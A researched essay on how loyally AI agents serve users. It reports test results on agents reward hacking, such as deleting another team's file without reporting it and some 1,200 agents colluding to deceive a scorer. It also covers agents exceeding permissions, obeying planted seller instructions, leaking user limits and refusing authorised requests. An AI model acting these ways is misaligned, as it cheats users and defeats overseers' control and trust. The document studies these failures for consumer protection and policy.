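The same conflict arises with skills. A student who hands an essay to an agent gets what she wants that evening, but before the exam she may wish she had written it herself. An agent trained on immediate approval will tend to favor the present request. Immorlica and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they are after they have acted on the advice. That would reveal that a recommended hotel was noisy, but it might take months to reveal the student's regret. Later approval isn't a perfect guide either, because an agent could gradually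 change a user's tastes until she fully approved of what it did.

An agent also can't simply do whatever it predicts its user will be glad of. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) accepts that acting in someone's best interests may mean not fulfilling every request, but warns against denying people their autonomy. The agent has a better case for resisting a request when the user set the rule herself than when the agent inferred it. Even then, a reminder is often enough, and the man can still order the food after hearing about his January rule.

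### Would competition keep agents honest?

One view is that the market should keep w low on its own, because a provider that serves its users badly risks losing them to a rival. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general-purpose assistant has no reason to favour one merchant's revenue when a buyer is comparing several brands. It recommends that brands which want to sell through AI use a separate agent with an openly commercial role. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a similar approach, which the company started testing in September 2026, in which people can talk to business-sponsored agents after clicking an ad.

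Competition could even make the hotel commission benefit the traveller. A rival provider could book hotel B and pass £8 of the £12 commission on to her. She would get £82 of value instead of the £80 from hotel A, and the rival would keep £4 instead of £2.

Economic theory supports this argument under strict conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a theorem that says voluntary trade leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem assumes that people can trade everything they value, trading costs nothing, everyone has the same information and nobody has market power. They add that most work in economics concerns what happens when markets don't meet these conditions.

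The main weakness of the market for agents is that users have too little information to compare them. Suppose the value of the traveller's trips has a standard deviation of about £30 for reasons unrelated to the agent. She would need to take about 390 trips with each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting that one costs her £6 more per trip than the other. She would notice a loss of £60 per trip after a handful of trips. Competition should therefore prevent large abuses more reliably than small ones, which can still earn a provider a great deal across millions of bookings. A consumer organisation could detect smaller differences by sending many identical requests to several agents.

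A user who switches agents may also lose the notes that the old one built up over the years. Large retailers can limit the choice of agents too. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, so customers may not be able to use an independent agent to buy there.

Competition is less effective at correcting poor proxy objectives. Customers choose agents largely by how helpful they seem, and much of the training rewards the same thing. If customers prefer an agent that flatters them or reports success too confidently, competing providers will have a reason to supply one.

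## How often do agents depart from their users' wishes?

In tests published in December 2026, AI agents cheated on their tasks in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. In simulated shops and negotiations, agents took the first offer, overpaid, or revealed how much their user was willing to spend. Researchers built all of these situations, so the figures don't measure how often the same things happen in daily use. Most of the measured departures look like mistakes or habits from training. There is much less evidence on whether advertising and commissions change what an assistant recommends.

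### Cheating to finish a task

An agent trained on a proxy objective, such as passing a test, can learn to meet it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that compares how often 20 models reward hack. For each model, Gray Swan measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each of 25 scenarios, then averaged those shares.

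According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the company counted three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with whatever scored the agent's work, reaching the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

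| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

An average of 4% could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one of the 25 and never in the others. In the second case, a user whose work resembled that one scenario would be cheated far more often than the average suggests. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, the same as Fable 5.2, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one model is more faithful than another, but chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 60%.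 Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

An agent pursuing its task can also harm outsiders. This happened during a 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) mentions several such incidents, including this one.

### What the rates mean for ordinary work

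Test designers look for situations that give an agent an opportunity and a reason to cheat, and many everyday tasks offer neither. Suppose that one in 50 of a person's tasks offers a similar opportunity and reason, and that an agent then cheats as often as it did in Gray Swan's scenarios. At a rate of 4.1%, it would cheat on about one task in 1,200, and at 62.8%, on about one in 80. The one-in-50 figure is invented, and the real one probably differs a lot between booking restaurants and repairing software.

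Small changes to a test can also greatly change how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that used six leading models and could see their teammates' work. When agents were told that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to see. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

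The habit carried over to new problems, where 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. A company that runs a team of agents could therefore see more cheating than it would expect from tests of single agents. Faisal reports a similar case outside Vaid's experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

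Agents cheat less when told not to, but some still cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of computer-security puzzles and checked 1,518 records of their work. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more often with these instructions.

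Estimates of how often agents cheat can differ widely between studies. According to Kouremetis, NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of the records from one security benchmark, whereas he found it in 37.1% of apparent successes. NIST's percentage also counts failed attempts, but that explains only a small part of the gap, because dishonest passes made up about 15% of all attempts in Kouremetis's study (37.1% of the 41.5% that appeared to succeed). The two also examined different models and used different detection methods. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. AISI describes its own cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

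OpenAI has come closer to measuring ordinary work with a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison doesn't show how common the misbehaviour was, as the rate could have fallen from 2% to 1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%. OpenAI was also judging its own product. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, with some safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, because a model can become more careful in routine programming and less careful in security tests.

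User complaints give some idea of what goes wrong outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 6% as reward hacking, and a report could have more than one label. About 79% described either no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, and 3.4% described severe harm. The collectors did not verify the incidents, and people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about a job that went well, so the collection can't show how common these problems are. The reports suggest that users complain more about agents doing too much than about agents faking success, though faked success is harder to notice.

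Reward hacking mostly follows from training. NIST traces it to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for its results. The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, which discusses the collected complaints, argues that models have learned that finishing a task usually earns more reward than respecting a safeguard and leaving the task undone. Business models don't explain the pattern well, since agents sold by the same company, Google, ranged from 8.0% to 62.8% in Gray Swan's tests.

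### Choosing from a page of products

Researchers can learn how agents choose in shopping experiments by changing one detail of a product and seeing whether the choice changes. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time, from toothpaste to washing machines. They asked agents to choose a good product for a typical person and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels.

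Some tests had one right answer. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 points higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one 28.7% of the time. Errors became rarer as the differences grew, so the most common mistakes cost users the least. GPT-4o, an older model, missed a 1% discount about a quarter of the time, which would cost its user 0.25% of the price on average.

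The remaining tests involved trade-offs between products. Allouah and colleagues estimated how much each feature multiplies the odds that an agent chooses a product:

new odds = old odds × eᵇ

Here b is the size of the feature's effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick", which a shop gives to products it endorses, has a b of 1.06, so it multiplies the odds by 2.89. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The label raises them to 0.321, a 24.3% chance.

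The table applies this to a product that would otherwise have a 10% chance. The last two rows are calculated from the published estimates, assuming the rest of the page stays the same.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
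| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Move to top row, with "Sponsored" label | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

All three models were less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored". But sellers usually buy ads to get a better position, and with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the better position helped a product far more than the label hurt it. With either model, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price, and the agent would be as likely to choose it as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could charge only about 17% more.

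Position still affected the agents' choices when they received a plain text list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. The preferences also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models picked it about 25% of the time, so they can't all have matched a typical person's wishes. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top.

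The shop didn't pay the models' developers for favouring the top row, so these are errors rather than signs of a hidden loyalty. Allouah and colleagues point out that people also favour products near the top of a page, so the agents may be no worse than their users, but the experiment had no human comparison group. The models date from 2025, and newer releases generally made fewer mistakes in the tests with one right answer.

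### Buying in a simulated market

A single page of products leaves out much of what a shopping agent does, such as searching and asking sellers questions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses. The customers wanted Mexican food or building work. Their agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid.

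The researchers measured what the customer gained from each purchase:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value of a suitable purchase at twice the average price of the items. If a customer's dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable meal is worth $40 to her, so she gains $22 when she pays $18. She loses the full $18 if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating she asked for. A real customer would probably still enjoy that meal, so this scoring can exaggerate the loss from a poor match.

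When the researchers supplied the three businesses that best matched each request, the best agents came close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

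The agents also strongly favoured the first offer, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Taking the first of several equal offers does not hurt the customer, but an agent that never waits will miss a better offer that arrives a moment later. In such a market, a restaurant could gain more by replying faster than by lowering its prices. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this bias may partly explain why more search results did harm. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive its first offer from one of them.

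Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. Mistakes were the likely cause because the researchers told each agent to maximise its customer's gain and gave it no competing reward. The experiment can therefore show how much customers lose through agents' mistakes, but not how much more they would lose if the agents had a conflict of interest.

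### Bargaining for someone else

Companies already offer agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives the examples of Pine AI, which negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle with each other over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. They told the buyer's and seller's agents the retail price, but told only the seller's agent the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest possible price.

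Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets, and some offered more than the retail price. Agents with larger budgets also settled more readily and got smaller discounts on the same products, even though they were still instructed to pay as little as possible. Priyanshu and colleagues similarly found that many models steered wealthier users towards more expensive options. Agents can therefore show a bias that would benefit a company earning commission on each sale, even when no commission is paid.

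The choice of seller's agent affected the price more than the choice of buyer's agent. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the average discount differed by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers' agents, or £520 on a £20,000 car. When GPT-3.5 was buying, it differed by 14.9 points between the best and worst sellers' agents, or £2,980 on the same car. A dealer might therefore gain more from a better agent than a customer would. But GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator in the study, and the difference could be smaller between stronger models.

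People want more from a negotiator than a good price. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested whether 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, kept to the duties of a human agent. The models had to protect the simulated user's secrets, ask for approval when necessary, and follow new limits if the user changed her mind halfway through.

| Result | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|
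| Negotiations that succeeded without a breach of duty | 6–75% |
| Negotiations in which the agent revealed the user's limit | 2–80% |
| Negotiations in which it skipped a required approval | 2–23% |
| Negotiations with a planted instruction in which it obeyed the other side | 5–57% |
| Agreements that breached at least one duty | 18–96% |

Across all the models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty. The user's limit is the worst price she would accept, and an agent that revealed it in a single sentence could lose everything it would otherwise have won for her. A program that followed fixed rules succeeded faithfully 92% of the time, so the tasks were possible. Models that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful, but a user couldn't conclude from a closed deal that the agent had followed her instructions.

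Commercial models have similar weaknesses. In tests reported in *Loyal Agents*, GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease requirements while negotiating a rental. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites research in which models gave in to people who persisted, and other research in which models gave in where a person would not have. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) cites findings that agents serve their users worse when dealing with other agents.

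Training may explain part of this. According to *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, developers have rarely trained or tested agents to defend one person's interests against the person they are talking to. Most agents work for whoever is giving them instructions, so cooperating is usually right, but in a negotiation it helps the other side. Exceeding a stated budget looks more like a plain error, because the agent had an explicit limit.

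Small losses on individual deals could add up to a large total cost. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that companies can use agents to bargain with suppliers that aren't worth a human negotiator's time. Any systematic error or gain would then recur across all those deals.

### Advertising and commissions

The "Sponsored" labels in Allouah's mock shop stood for ads that sellers buy from the shop. A seller could also pay the company behind the agent, as in the hotel example, and the user might see no sign of it. Neither the shopping experiment nor the simulated market tested that kind of payment.

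OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT. In September 2025 it also announced Instant Checkout, which lets people buy products inside ChatGPT, as Allouah and colleagues note. OpenAI can be held to its assurance that ads don't influence the answers, but the assurance isn't a measurement of that influence, and it doesn't show how other providers treat commissions.

A direct test would compare an assistant's recommendations before and after a seller starts paying. Suppose it recommended a hotel in 50% of its answers before the payments and 55% afterwards. A tester would need about 1,560 identical requests in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A consumer organisation could afford that many requests, but it would have to know when the payments began and rule out a model update, which can shift choices without any payment, as the Gemini update did.

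Without such a comparison, the evidence is indirect and easy to misread. For example, agents that penalise a visible "Sponsored" label might still favour a seller that pays an unlabelled commission.

How a provider is paid can also affect how its agent works. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses providers that charge by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word. Such a provider earns more if its agent writes or reasons at greater length than the task requires. It can also cut its costs by secretly using a cheaper model. A flat monthly fee would remove the incentive for padding, because extra text would then cost the provider money, but the provider would still have an incentive to use a cheaper model.

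Even paying a provider for results may not align its incentives with the user's. Suppose the provider receives 40% of the value of the finished work. A cheap model produces work worth £8 and costs £1 to run, while a better one produces work worth £10 and costs £2. The provider keeps £2.20 from the cheap model and £2 from the better one, so it chooses the cheap one. It would prefer the better model only if its share were above 50%.

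The paper derives a threshold of this kind and estimates how output quality rises with the number of tokens for six pairs of open-weight models. In its simulations, users and providers learned to behave roughly as the theory predicts. These results are evidence about what a pricing scheme rewards, but they don't show that any company pads its agents' work or secretly swaps models.

### Sellers who write for agents

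Sellers can try to influence an agent without paying its provider, much as Lanier expected advertisers to do. Allouah and colleagues tested a mild version of this by having a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal more to the buying agent. They told the model not to invent features, then compared 200 choices made with the old description and 200 made with the new one.

Rewriting a product's description, without changing the product, its price or its rating, raised its share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. About three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. A seller's gain doesn't necessarily harm the buyer, because a clearer description might help an agent recognise a suitable product. If every seller rewrote its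 descriptions, the effects might partly cancel out.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether businesses could sway agents with dishonest methods, including false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and planted text posing as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most, though Gemini was vulnerable to the most forceful planted instructions in the restaurant market. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid more to businesses that displayed false credentials or claims of popularity.

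Newer models can still be misled. In *Loyal Agents*, GPT-5.5 changed its financial advice in response to fabricated endorsements and pressure to act quickly, even though it had information about how much cash the user needed to keep available. Falling for a false endorsement is an error, but such errors won't be random, because sellers can profit from provoking them.

An agent that resists manipulation by outsiders can still cheat on its task. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting planted instructions in Gray Swan's tests, although they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A user who chooses an agent only for its low cheating rate could end up with one that sellers can manipulate more easily.

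These experiments measure how agents respond to manipulation, not how many real sellers attempt it. Neither shopping experiment gave its agents a memory that lasted from one purchase to the next, so neither tested how a seller could influence what an agent bought months later by getting a false note into its memory.

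## What would keep an agent loyal to its user?

An agent can depart from its user's wishes because its goal reflects them poorly, because its provider earns more from a different choice, or because sellers and publishers have influenced what it reads. Most proposals for keeping agents loyal mainly address the provider's interests. The table shows what each proposal could do about the three causes.

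| Remedy | Poorly specified goals | Provider's interests | Outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to serve the user | Partly, by requiring care | Yes | Partly, by requiring care |
| Disclosing or banning commissions | No | Yes | No |
| Agent that the user pays for | No | Partly | No |
| Agent that the user runs herself | No | Mostly | No |
| Profile that can move to a rival | If users notice the problem | If users notice the problem | If users notice the problem |
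| Independent testing | If the tests cover it | If the tests cover it | If the tests cover it |
| Written rules of conduct | If the model follows them | If the provider restricts itself | Partly |

### Duties borrowed from human agents

A lawyer, estate agent or other human agent owes legal duties to the person they act for, known as the principal. The duty of loyalty requires the agent to put the principal's interests ahead of their own, and the duty of care requires them to do the job with reasonable skill. The agent must also disclose facts that matter to the principal, such as a payment from the other side. Lawyers call someone with duties like these a fiduciary.

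*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of how an AI agent could fail its user. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The purchase is within the user's budget, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

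*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that an AI agent can't itself owe its user a legal duty of loyalty, because the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it and software has no money to pay damages. Courts are also unlikely to impose the duty on the company behind the agent, because an agency relationship would require the user to control the company's actions directly. The paper therefore proposes that Congress create the duty by statute.

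The idea is older than AI agents. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook and Google resemble doctors and lawyers in that people give them sensitive information, can't check what they do with it, and depend on them not to misuse it. He wanted these companies to owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's.

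AI agents fit this idea better than social networks do, since they spend money and make commitments in the user's name. Noam Kolt applied agency law to AI agents in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). But he argued that the usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and legal penalties) may work poorly on systems that act very fast, at large scale and for reasons nobody can interpret.

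Genasci Smith and colleagues propose four obligations for companies that develop or offer agents. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and prevent it from steering users towards the companies' own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests. They could use data from a task only to carry out that task, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's consent before the agent took some high-stakes actions. These obligations would first apply in sectors such as health care and finance, so they would probably not protect a traveller booking a hotel at first.

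Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen made the best-known objection to Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors owe duties to its shareholders. If the company makes its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, the directors can't put both shareholders and users first. Khan and Pozen feared that a duty to users would be too weak to change the business and would distract from stronger measures such as competition policy.

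Balkin replied that duties to shareholders don't excuse a company from obeying the law, so a statute protecting users would come first. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in health care and finance already have duties to patients and clients that sometimes override those to shareholders. These replies answer the legal objection, but a provider would still have an incentive to prefer the hotel that pays it £12 to the one that pays £2, and could expect nobody to notice.

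Enforcement matters as much as the duty, because the traveller loses £6 without knowing it and so won't sue. Suppose a provider with a turnover of £500 million steers a million bookings this way and earns an extra £10 million. If regulators have a 10% chance of catching it, the expected penalty is only £5 million, even with a fine of 10% of turnover (£50 million). Leaving aside compensation and lost customers, steering would be unprofitable only if the chance of detection exceeded 20%.

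### Promising loyalty in a contract

A provider could also accept these duties voluntarily. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) proposes contracts that define loyalty as specific behaviour that an outsider can check, such as disclosing any seller's payment that influences a recommendation. He wrote the report for *Loyal Agents*, a joint project of Stanford and the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports.

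In April 2026, Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found none that accepted duties of this kind. The terms mostly made users responsible for relying on the output, and paying for a higher tier generally didn't change that. But companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because lawyers could otherwise lose the legal protection for what their clients tell them. Greenwood concludes that the consumer terms are a market choice rather than a necessity. However, a single consumer has little power to negotiate the kind of promise that a law firm can require before it buys.

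Greenwood tested his approach by giving GPT-4o-mini explicit duties to its user and running it through 47 scenarios. An AI judge approved the model's conduct in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. The model's failures included refusing requests the user had authorised.

Only three scenarios tested whether payments from sellers influenced the model. It passed all three, but a model influenced by such payments 60% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing them all. The test also can't show how a provider that earns commissions would train or instruct its own agent.

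### What consumer law already requires

Existing consumer law covers some of these problems. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance isn't legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but breaking the law it explains can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

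The regulator says, for example, that a service whose agent finds deals for customers should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The CMA's companion paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), adds that an agent is likely to be breaking the law if it steers, pressures or misleads people in ways that harm their economic interests. A provider that secretly steered the traveller towards hotel B would therefore probably be acting illegally in the UK already. The CMA also expects businesses to test and monitor their agents and fix problems quickly, so its guidance covers honest mistakes as well as hidden commissions.

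In the EU, the Digital Markets Act already prohibits designated large platforms from favouring their own products. The European Commission published a proposal for a broader reform, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026, but the Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and allow the Commission to fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect several countries.

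The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf, according to Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group, and thinks the proposal leaves users to do too much to protect themselves. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well from problems with agents. The ban on manipulative interfaces seems to fit an agent that asks leading questions better than one that books a hotel without showing its user any alternatives.

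The US has no comprehensive federal law on AI agents. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its guidelines call for disclosure of connections that could affect an endorsement's credibility. But Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the FTC's AI cases from 2024 targeted false marketing, such as DoNotPay's exaggerated claims about an AI lawyer, rather than conflicts of interest.

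In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that addresses the problem more directly. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a company may be deceiving consumers under the statement if it distorts an AI system's output to serve undisclosed objectives. This could apply to hidden commissions, but the statement also covers undisclosed ideological aims. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw it, arguing that the government should not be the arbiter of truth. A rule limited to commercial payments would avoid most of this objection, because it is much easier to tell whether a hotel paid a commission than whether an agent's account of politics is accurate.

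### Disclosing commissions or banning them

A traveller who is told that an agent earns a commission on the hotel it recommends may still not know about a hotel that pays no commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative if they dislike what they learn. They cite Amazon's shopping agent, which can also buy from other websites. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether the company's advertising relationships affect the recommendations. Disclosure would be more useful if the agent also had to show the best option that pays no commission.

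A ban on commissions would remove the conflict, but also any discount that a provider might fund from them. Another rule would let providers accept commissions only if they passed on the full amount to the user. In the earlier example, hotel A would then be worth £82 to the traveller and hotel B £86, so an agent that chose B would be serving her. The provider would have to charge her a fee instead. However, hotels might raise their prices to pay for larger commissions, and the rule would not prevent fake reviews.

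### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act would require more than disclosure. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it is pending before a Senate committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June discussion draft, Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would bar an agent from benefiting itself to the user's detriment, causing her foreseeable harm, or acting against her instructions or reasonable expectations. The agent would have to act as carefully as an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that she can inspect. It could not use her data for advertising, and she could not waive these protections by accepting terms of service.

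The draft bans conduct that benefits the agent and defines the agent as software, but a commission benefits the company that provides the software. The ban on foreseeable harm would probably cover hotel B anyway, but naming the provider would make the rule clearer.

The duty of care could also help with poor goals and outside influence, for example if an agent trusted an obviously fake review. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Someone who asks an agent to book "a good hotel in New York" could get a much more expensive room than they expected, and the user, the hotel and the provider might all blame one another.

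The bill would also increase competition between agents. Platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to give outside agents access on the same terms as users, so a large retailer could no longer block them outright. Platforms could still set security standards and charge fees in proportion to their costs. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how much this access would expose platforms to attack.

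### Paying for an agent or running one

Davis Wright Tremaine expects duties like these to push providers away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. A provider that earns enough from its users needs sellers' money less, but it can still take it. A subscription therefore protects the traveller only if the provider also gives up commissions or commits not to let them influence the agent.

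Someone who runs an agent on her own computer can avoid a provider's commissions. But the model still has the tendencies from its training, and a seller's hidden text can still mislead it. She may also have fewer safeguards. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent whose makers designed it without safety guardrails. In February 2026, an AI security researcher at Meta reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox, even though she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval.

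Warner's draft treats people who run their own agents as providers, so they would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use a platform's official interface. This requirement might discourage the people whose agents are most independent.

### Portable profiles and independent tests

If the traveller could read and edit her agent's profile of her, she could correct a note saying she always wants a chain hotel. If she could also move the profile to a rival agent, she wouldn't have to start again with one that knew nothing about her. The CMA warns that people may otherwise become locked in to one company's agents, and it supports common technical standards that would make switching easier.

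Being able to move her notes to another agent doesn't help the user find out which agent serves her best, and she would need hundreds of trips to detect a loss of £6 per trip. Moving the notes also risks her privacy, because the new provider could infer illness or money problems from them.

Independent testers could supply the missing comparison and test for all three causes by giving an agent an easy way to cheat, adding a commission and planting a fake review. Consumer Reports plans to test benchmarks that measure loyalty. But a provider could train its agent to do well on a known benchmark without making it more loyal elsewhere, so testers would need to keep some scenarios secret and repeat the tests after each update.

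Under Warner's draft, an agent certified by an approved independent body would be presumed to comply with its duties. The draft would bar the body from getting most of its revenue from a single provider. But a body that got 45% from each of two providers would still qualify, and it could hardly afford to lose either one by refusing to certify its agent.

### Written rules of conduct

Companies can also write rules for their own models. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In Gray Swan's storage test, an agent that followed this code would report that it couldn't free enough space instead of deleting another team's file.

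Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so its effect is unknown. Kouremetis's experiment suggests that written rules reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. Agents that follow such rules will also abandon some tasks that users wanted done. A company that writes the rules for its own agents may also leave out rules against the conflicts of interest that earn it money.

### Where loyalty should stop

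An agent that cared only about its user could harm other people. If the traveller had to cancel her trip, her agent might get a refund by falsely telling the hotel that her mother had died. On another trip, it might book tables at five restaurants for the same evening, let her choose at the last minute and cancel the other four. Each restaurant may allow cancellations, but if thousands of agents did this, many tables would stay empty.

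Human agents have no duty to follow unlawful instructions, and those who commit fraud for a client can be liable themselves. A lawyer must keep a client's secrets but may not lie to a court. By the same reasoning, an AI agent booking a hotel could refuse to reveal that the traveller would pay £600, but it shouldn't invent a cheaper offer from a rival hotel.

The duties in Warner's draft protect the user from foreseeable harm but don't mention harm to anyone else. The draft lets platforms exclude agents that repeatedly assist fraud or malicious activity. Companies that may themselves be selling to the agent's user would therefore partly decide what counts as abuse, and they could be tempted to include hard bargaining. Consumer law would not help a small hotel that a customer's agent had deceived, though ordinary fraud law might.

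Fixed rules will also miss some harmful requests. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically. A harmful request can spread through a chain of agents that delegate to one another if each checks only for clear violations. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is doubtful in its context, and then to challenge it or ask a person to verify it.

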